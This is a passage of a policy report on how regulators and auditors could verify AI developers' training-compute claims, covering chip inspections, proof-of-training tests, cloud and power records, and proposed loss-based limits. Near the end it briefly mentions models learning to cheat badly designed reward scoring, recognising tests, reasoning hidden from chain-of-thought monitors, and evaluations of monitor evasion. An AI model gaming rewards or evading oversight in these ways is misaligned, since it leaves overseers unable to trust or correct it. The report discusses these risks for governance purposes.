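| Operation counters on chips | yes | yes, on chips that have them | no |
| Proof of which model answered | no | no | links an answer to a set of weights |

### Company records and auditors

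Developers already keep the most useful records, which are logs of the chips a run used, when it stopped and restarted, and how many tokens the model processed. With these logs, an auditor can do the two standard compute calculations and explain why their results differ, while outsiders have to guess. For PaLM, a log of the stoppages would show whether downtime explains the gap between the two totals.

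Finding unreported runs takes more work. A company with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If its reported runs add up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the auditor has to trace the other three quarters of that compute to experiments, answering customers' questions and other work. Employees may know about an unreported run, and five of the eight treaty proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten include whistleblower protections.

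Checking the released model is easier. The auditor can compute a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the weights at the end of the run and compare it with the hash of the weights on the company's servers. Changing even one weight would change the hash.

An auditor has to trust that the company's logs are genuine and complete, and the public has to trust the auditor. Under Illinois's coming audit requirement, a company that wrongly placed all its models below 10^26 operations would not have to hire an auditor.

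### METR at Anthropic

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn from a developer's internal records, and how little of it may reach the public. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Training compute mattered because its faster growth could also have explained the faster progress.

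Anthropic gave METR broad access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training-compute figures "in many relevant domains", records of pretraining and reinforcement learning, improvements in compute utilisation and test scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

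METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that the faster rise was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Anthropic's training compute could still have been growing, as long as its growth had not sped up enough to explain the scores.

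Readers cannot check that conclusion themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. METR's public version includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of support is missing.

Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing partly that the details were commercially sensitive (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

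METR is fairly independent but relies on the companies' cooperation. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free access to their models. Anthropic invited METR and supplied the data. METR was studying the pace of research, so its report does not confirm Anthropic's later claim that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP.

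In October, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. The access excludes model architecture, which may prevent the evaluators from counting operations, since the calculation needs the number of parameters used for each token. They could still estimate compute from chip time if Anthropic showed them the logs.

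### Does the EU still rely on self-reporting?

Unlike METR, which needed an invitation, a regulator can have legal powers to demand information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) examined the approaches of the EU, the UK and the revoked US executive order, and found that all of them relied on figures reported by the companies. None had an independent technical way to verify a compute total or to confirm that a company had disclosed every relevant training run.

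The EU's position has since changed, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request a company's technical documentation, which must include training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. It can also demand any other information it needs to judge whether the company has complied.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when that information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate systemic risk. The Commission can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. It may request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

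The Act's fines also apply to a company that intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million.

These powers weaken Ansari's finding but do not overturn it. The company still supplies the compute total, and evaluating the finished model is a poor way to check it. Tests measure what the model can do, and access to the weights would show how many parameters it has, but neither reveals how many tokens or chip-hours the developer used. The Commission would have to compare the reported total with other records, such as training logs and energy bills, which it can now demand.

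The documentation duty also covers general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP, though many open models are exempt. The Commission can therefore question a developer that says its model is just under the line. Unreported training runs are harder for it to find, since neither article mentions inspecting data centres.

California has less to work with. SB 53's ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk, so a wrong operation count might not break it.

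### Cloud bills and electricity

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider's billing records separately show how many chips the developer used and for how long. Ansari rates this information as ready to use now. A regulator can convert the chip-hours into FLOP and compare the result with the total the developer reported.

For example, a developer might report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model while its cloud bills list 20 million H100-hours. At 40% utilisation, those hours could provide about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Experiments and other work might account for the difference, but the regulator would have good reason to ask about it. The regulator would also have to trust the cloud provider's records, which do not cover chips the developer owns or rents elsewhere.

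Providers could also use software to distinguish training from other work. Ansari reports that classifiers using power consumption, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Because large training runs are rare, most of the jobs flagged in practice could still be false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 jobs were large runs and the software was 95% accurate for both kinds of job, it would find nine or ten of them but also flag about 50 others. Nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers work when a customer is trying to mislead them.

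Electricity data can set an upper limit on how much computation a site has done. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or about 1 kilowatt per chip. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours and therefore about 70 gigawatt-hours, which a 100-megawatt site would use in 29 days. Even at 100% utilisation, the run would take about 28 gigawatt-hours. If a site with only H100s used less than that, it did not complete such a run with 16-bit arithmetic.

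A high electricity bill is much weaker evidence of training, because climate simulations and answering users' questions also use power. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as training, and considers the method ready only for coarse detection.

Power use and cooling equipment also help investigators find sites that nobody has declared. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government could probably find more, although locating a chip does not reveal what it has computed.

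### Shavit's inspection scheme

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, designed a system to find large training runs even if the developer did not report them. The plan described by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, combines records kept by the chips with records kept by the developer:

1. Governments track specialised AI chips from the factory, so inspectors know who owns each one.
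2. At random times, built-in software on each chip saves a copy of the model weights in its memory and records a hash of them.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and copies of the weights from different stages of training.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read their logs and look for signs of tampering.
5. The developer supplies a transcript that explains each logged hash, and inspectors test whether the transcript is genuine.

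A genuine transcript shows how much compute the run used. Because inspectors choose which chips to inspect, they can also find a run the developer left out.

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip, because finding evidence of a prohibited run on one is enough. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and the limit is PaLM's training compute. Weights saved before a run reaches the limit are not evidence of a violation, so Shavit calculates the chance of catching a run that continues to at least twice the limit. For a run of twice the limit, the compute above the limit would take about 82 H100s a year at full speed.

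Each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, so the chance that it does so at least once in a 30-day inspection period is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is therefore 82/100,000 × 0.95, or about 0.08%. With about 2,980 inspections spread over the year, the chance of missing every such chip is:

(1 − 0.00078)^2,980 ≈ 10%

Inspectors would therefore have a 90% chance of catching the run if they examined a number of chips equal to about 3% of the company's total. The table gives Shavit's figures for other limits at the same probability.

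| Limit on training compute (FLOP) | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Enforcing a limit near the American thresholds would take about one-fiftieth as many inspections as enforcing the PaLM-scale line, because a larger training run has to use more chips or use them for longer.

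Shavit also estimated the work needed to find training runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to make about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Epoch AI now counts 20.2 million chips, which would take about 470 inspectors under the same assumption about speed.

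The system depends on chip makers installing honest logging software, on accurate records of who owns the chips, and on competent inspectors. Shavit intended it to keep developers' data and models confidential, but left how to do this as one of several unsolved problems. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Some newer ones would need exemptions because they do other scientific work, and the software cannot reliably distinguish that work from training. Shavit called the plan a high-level design rather than a system ready to build, and its numbers were calculated rather than measured in a trial.

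### Testing a training transcript

Shavit's inspections work only if someone can tell a genuine transcript from an invented one. Repeating the whole run would do this but would take as much compute as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed less compute-intensive tests for what they call proof-of-training-data.

The developer fixes the order of the data and the random starting values before training, and saves the weights at regular intervals. After training, it gives the checker the data, the code and all the saved weights. The checker looks at every interval for signs that the model has just learned the text the developer says it used, then retrains a few intervals to see whether the results match the saved weights.

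The test for recent learning uses the model's tendency to predict text slightly better just after training on it. For each passage, the checker calculates:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

This number should jump when the developer trains on the passage and then gradually fall. The checker compares the size of the jump with the changes for unseen text over the same interval. By definition, 10% of unseen passages fall in the bottom tenth of those changes. If only 2% of the supposed training passages fall in that range, the developer skipped at most about 20% (2% divided by 10%) of the text it claims to have used.

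Retraining an interval can reveal a different kind of false claim, in which the developer used more text than the transcript lists. Training on only the listed text should not reproduce the next saved weights. Even two runs on the same text differ slightly because of hardware noise, so the checker allows a small gap between the retrained and saved weights, measured relative to how far the weights moved during the interval.

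Retraining is the more important check for compute thresholds, because a company trying to stay below a line would want to understate its training compute. Retraining could also expose a company that reported half its true tokens and half its true chip-hours, a deception that the consistency check applied to DeepSeek-V3 would miss.

Choi and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-2 Small and on Pythia, a family of small open models. Memorisation of training data was highest right after the interval in which the model trained on it, and the pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. The tests detected many kinds of false transcripts, including every known attack on earlier schemes of this kind. They added as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about half of what Google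 used to train PaLM.

The results are promising, but the methods have no mathematical guarantee of catching a false transcript, and they can miss small changes to the data. The checker also sees the developer's data and weights, so the developer must trust it to keep them secret. As of 2026, the approach is still at the research stage. Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight treaty proposals included some form of proof of training, three included rerunning declared workloads, and seven included on-site inspectors.

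### Is this the model that users get?

A transcript can connect a training run to a set of weights, but a customer using a model over the internet cannot see which weights produced the answer. Anthropic and several partners released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026 to address this, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

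The provider first publishes a mathematical fingerprint of the model, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare. It can then attach a cryptographic proof to each answer, showing that the model with that fingerprint produced it. The customer checks the proof without seeing the weights. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model, the proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in 17 seconds.

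FlashProve on its own reveals nothing about how the developer trained the model. But if a regulator confirmed that a reported run produced the weights with the published fingerprint, each proof would show that a customer was using that model. Customers would have to trust the regulator's work and the checking software, but not the provider.

Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, which rules out routine use for now. Ticong adds in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the tests used a special version of Llama with whole-number arithmetic. None of 192 answers generated with ordinary arithmetic matched that version's preferred token at every position, so providers could not just add the proofs to their existing services. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve for Claude.

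### Counting operations on the chip

The most direct way to measure compute would be for every chip to count its operations and report the total in a form the owner cannot alter. A regulator could then add up the totals for all the chips used in a training run. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point for governance but also the least secure.

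Other designs would add new hardware. In one, thousands of small security blocks on the chip reduce a usage allowance as the chip operates, and the chip needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need a number equal to about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor the AI chip's instructions and data. Nobody has published measurements of how much this would slow the AI chip.

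With any of these designs, regulators would have to trust the chip maker and whoever controls the licences. They would also need the developer's records to interpret the total. A chip's count includes operations repeated to save memory, even though the EU tells companies to leave those operations out, and it does not separate failed experiments from the run that produced the released model.

On-chip counting is the least mature of the monitoring methods Ansari assessed in detail. Governments would need it most for an international treaty, where they might not trust one another's records. The study cites an assessment that found no working prototypes, and an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the technology and another 4 years to deploy it widely. If they had started when the study appeared in April 2026, the chips would be widely used between late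 2031 and 2034.

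## What has been proposed instead of a fixed compute line?

Chips that count their own operations are years away, and even a perfect count would be a less and less reliable guide to a model's capability. Some proposals keep the compute line but lower it or combine it with a threshold for company size. Others would test a model's abilities directly or measure how well it predicts text.

### A lower line for large companies

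Anthropic (2026) recommended in June, in its Advanced AI Framework, that the US government regulate companies whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the figure in American state laws. According to the summary in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, this would apply only if the company also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

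If algorithmic efficiency improves by three to ten times a year, lowering the line tenfold offsets only about one to two years of improvement. Anthropic therefore wants a government agency to review the criteria at least annually, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish, who defended the lower number in December, also wanted rules to account for what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

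The framework also partly addresses strong models below the line. A covered company would have to publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models it offers to outsiders, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. If the company had one model above 10^25 FLOP and a better one at 8 × 10^24, the report would cover both.

The developer would still count its own compute, but it would have to understate the total by much more to keep the largest models below the line. A company that trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP could get below the state laws' line by hiding a third of its compute, but it would have to hide 93% to get below 10^25. Disputes would move to models near the new line, and the framework's definition does not settle whether, for example, private synthetic data counts.

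### Research spending

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that regulation should depend on features of the company, such as its research spending. Anthropic uses spending only to narrow the group of companies that its compute line selects. If spending were the sole trigger, the rules would also cover a high-spending company whose best models were all trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

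GPT-5 shows why measuring research spending could be useful. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which could suggest that OpenAI's work had shrunk. Research spending would be less likely to give that impression because it would also include the company's experiments.

A company knows its research budget before the year starts, and its financial auditors can check the spending afterwards. A regulator can also compare the accounts with chip purchases and cloud bills. Deciding what counts as AI research is difficult, because a search company, for example, could record the same engineer's salary under AI or under its ordinary products.

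Anthropic's proposal uses research spending as an alternative to revenue, so it could also cover a laboratory that spends billions and sells nothing. Neither California's law nor the federal FRONTIER bill would treat such a laboratory as a large developer. A spending trigger would still miss a small company that cheaply adapted someone else's powerful open model. It also doesn't help a regulator choose which of a large company's models to test.

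### The classified test in Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains no compute figure. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

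Developers can ask for a decision while a model is under development. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and that release may come well before the public one. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

This system ignores the number of operations used in training, so a small model that is very good at breaking into computers could be covered, while a much larger model that is bad at it would not be. But the benchmark covers only cyber skills, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. Like any test of a finished model, it also comes too late to decide whether a training run may start.

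The order leaves the officials who set the benchmark to define "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

The White House finalised the framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model. The NSA's deputy director did not name the participants, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

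A secret test is harder for developers to train against, but it leaves them unsure whether a planned model will be covered. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes keeping the tests classified and publishing a simpler compute or capability screen. American export controls have long worked this way, publishing limits on encryption key length but keeping the methods of assessment secret. If officials chose a compute screen, compute would again be a first filter.

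De Mooy also doubts that companies feel free to refuse. In the two months after the order, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days.

### What log-perplexity measures

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, also called loss, and agree on limits based partly on it.

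A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate the loss, a tester runs the model on text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln(probability of the actual next token))

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the loss, is 0.77. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 2.15, which is roughly equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

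OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Public test questions often appear in training data, which inflates models' scores. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* gives this as the reason OpenAI prefers private text. Losses on code cannot be compared with losses on ordinary prose, because prose is usually harder to predict.

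The table lists the losses that Pachocki linked to particular abilities. The third column is e^(−loss), which is a kind of average probability that the model gives the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Average probability | Ability Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
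| A later model tested on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

### Pachocki's case for a limit

Pachocki sees pretraining as the stage that creates a model's hidden abilities, which prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out. Benchmarks go out of date because models eventually get nearly every question right, but OpenAI has been able to track loss from one generation to the next.

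A loss limit also avoids one of the main weaknesses of a compute threshold, which is that developers can get under it by training more efficiently. If a developer finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the loss stays the same. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, considered the measure "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

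Pachocki was particularly worried about AI systems improving pretraining themselves. He thought that, as soon as 2027, they could produce advances faster than researchers could improve methods of monitoring them. He proposed that developers agree not to cross a limit until monitoring reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out.

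OpenAI's chief scientist did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Deciding where to set a limit is also hard. Pachocki acknowledged that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He also noted that the lowest possible loss is unknown. If it were 0.4 for OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 17% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.6, the same step would remove 38% and would probably be a much larger advance.

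### Microsoft's figure of 0.819

Microsoft quickly published a comparable number. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's former chief executive, announced that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819. In a statement quoted by thezvi, he said this was "in the same ballpark" as the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison is valid because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text, with permission, and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well. One splits it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and the other into 200 longer tokens with an average loss of 1.00. Both have a total loss of 200, but the second model looks worse per token.

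Suleyman suggested using bits per byte instead, which divides the total by the length of the text:

bits per byte = total loss ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models then score 0.29. This removes the distortion caused by the tokenizer but not the distortion caused by the choice of text. A model trained heavily on code will do better on a code test than one trained mostly on prose, even if the second model is equally good in other subjects. Suleyman accepted that the industry would need other test sets, since most companies do not have access to OpenAI's code.

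### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss was not enough to limit dangerous models, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. His figures, reported by IT之家, compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes this internal version from the public one, so the two sets of scores are not interchangeable.

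The last three columns of the table apply three possible limits to Kaplan's figures. A loss limit stops any model whose loss is below the limit, and a capability limit stops any model whose score is above it.

| Model | Loss | Capability score | Loss limit of 0.89 | Loss limit of 0.903 | Capability limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
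| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | stopped | stopped | allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | allowed | allowed | stopped |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | allowed | stopped | stopped |

GPT-4.5 would be the first model to reach a loss limit, although o1 and o3 are both more capable. Any limit that stops o3 therefore also stops GPT-4.5. A limit of 0.903 separates o3 from o1, but their losses differ by only about 0.002, which could easily come from rounding or the choice of test text. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss even though their capability scores are 15.5 points apart.

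Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. thezvi also noticed in OpenAI's graph that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

These figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, but Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and had already acknowledged that reasoning raises capability without lowering loss. He could also argue that GPT-4.5 deserved attention first because its stronger pretraining would let later training achieve more. Even so, GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points at nearly the same loss, so a regulator would have to test the finished model to learn how dangerous it was.

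The comparison may also describe past models better than future ones. Most of Kaplan's examples come from a period when developers were making large gains from reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's graph, loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3, and a measure of pretraining is more informative when pretraining is improving.

Kaplan also objected that developers who are judged by a single number will find ways to manipulate it. Under a loss limit they would want a worse score, and could get one on OpenAI's test by leaving code out of pretraining and teaching the model to code later. His further objection was that a limit on pretraining could push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. If they reward a model for tasks with badly designed scoring, it may learn to cheat to raise its score.

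Kaplan added that Anthropic's larger models had done better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour. Scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). But he cautioned that models are also getting better at recognising tests, so these results are weak support for allowing larger pretraining runs. He agreed with Pachocki that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, but thought developers could partly compensate by using stronger models as monitors.

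Kaplan proposed combining several measures instead of setting one limit. Developers would test finished models on general benchmarks and on their ability to evade monitoring, and track how much AI was speeding up research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies. Developers would also wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

### Which proposals depend less on the company's word?

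Changing the measure does not necessarily make a claim easier to check. The table shows who could take each measurement, when, and what they would still need from the company.

| Proposal | Who can measure it | When | What still depends on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line at 10^25 FLOP | the developer, or an auditor with its training logs | estimated before training, counted afterwards | an honest and complete count |
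| Research spending | the company and its financial auditors | budgeted before the year, audited afterwards | what it classifies as AI research |
| Cyber benchmark under the executive order | the US government | once there is a model to test | whether it submits the model |
| Loss limit | anyone with the pretrained model and the test text | during or after pretraining | supplying the right model |
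| Kaplan's combination | the developer and outside auditors | mostly after later training | access to models and records |

Anthropic's lower compute line mainly changes the number a company reports. A loss limit does the same if developers calculate their own scores, as OpenAI and Microsoft did. The government benchmark reduces the need to trust a developer's figures, but only for companies that choose to take part.

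An outsider can measure a model's loss much more easily than its training compute. Running a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in about an hour and a half at 40% utilisation if it had enough memory. The tester would not need to know how many chips the developer had used or for how long. But the developer would have to provide a copy of the model from before its later training, with a fingerprint and records linking it to the version on sale.

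Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps hidden. Research spending could provide a clue, since the developer would still have to pay for chips and staff, but a regulator would need the developer's records to find out what they had produced.
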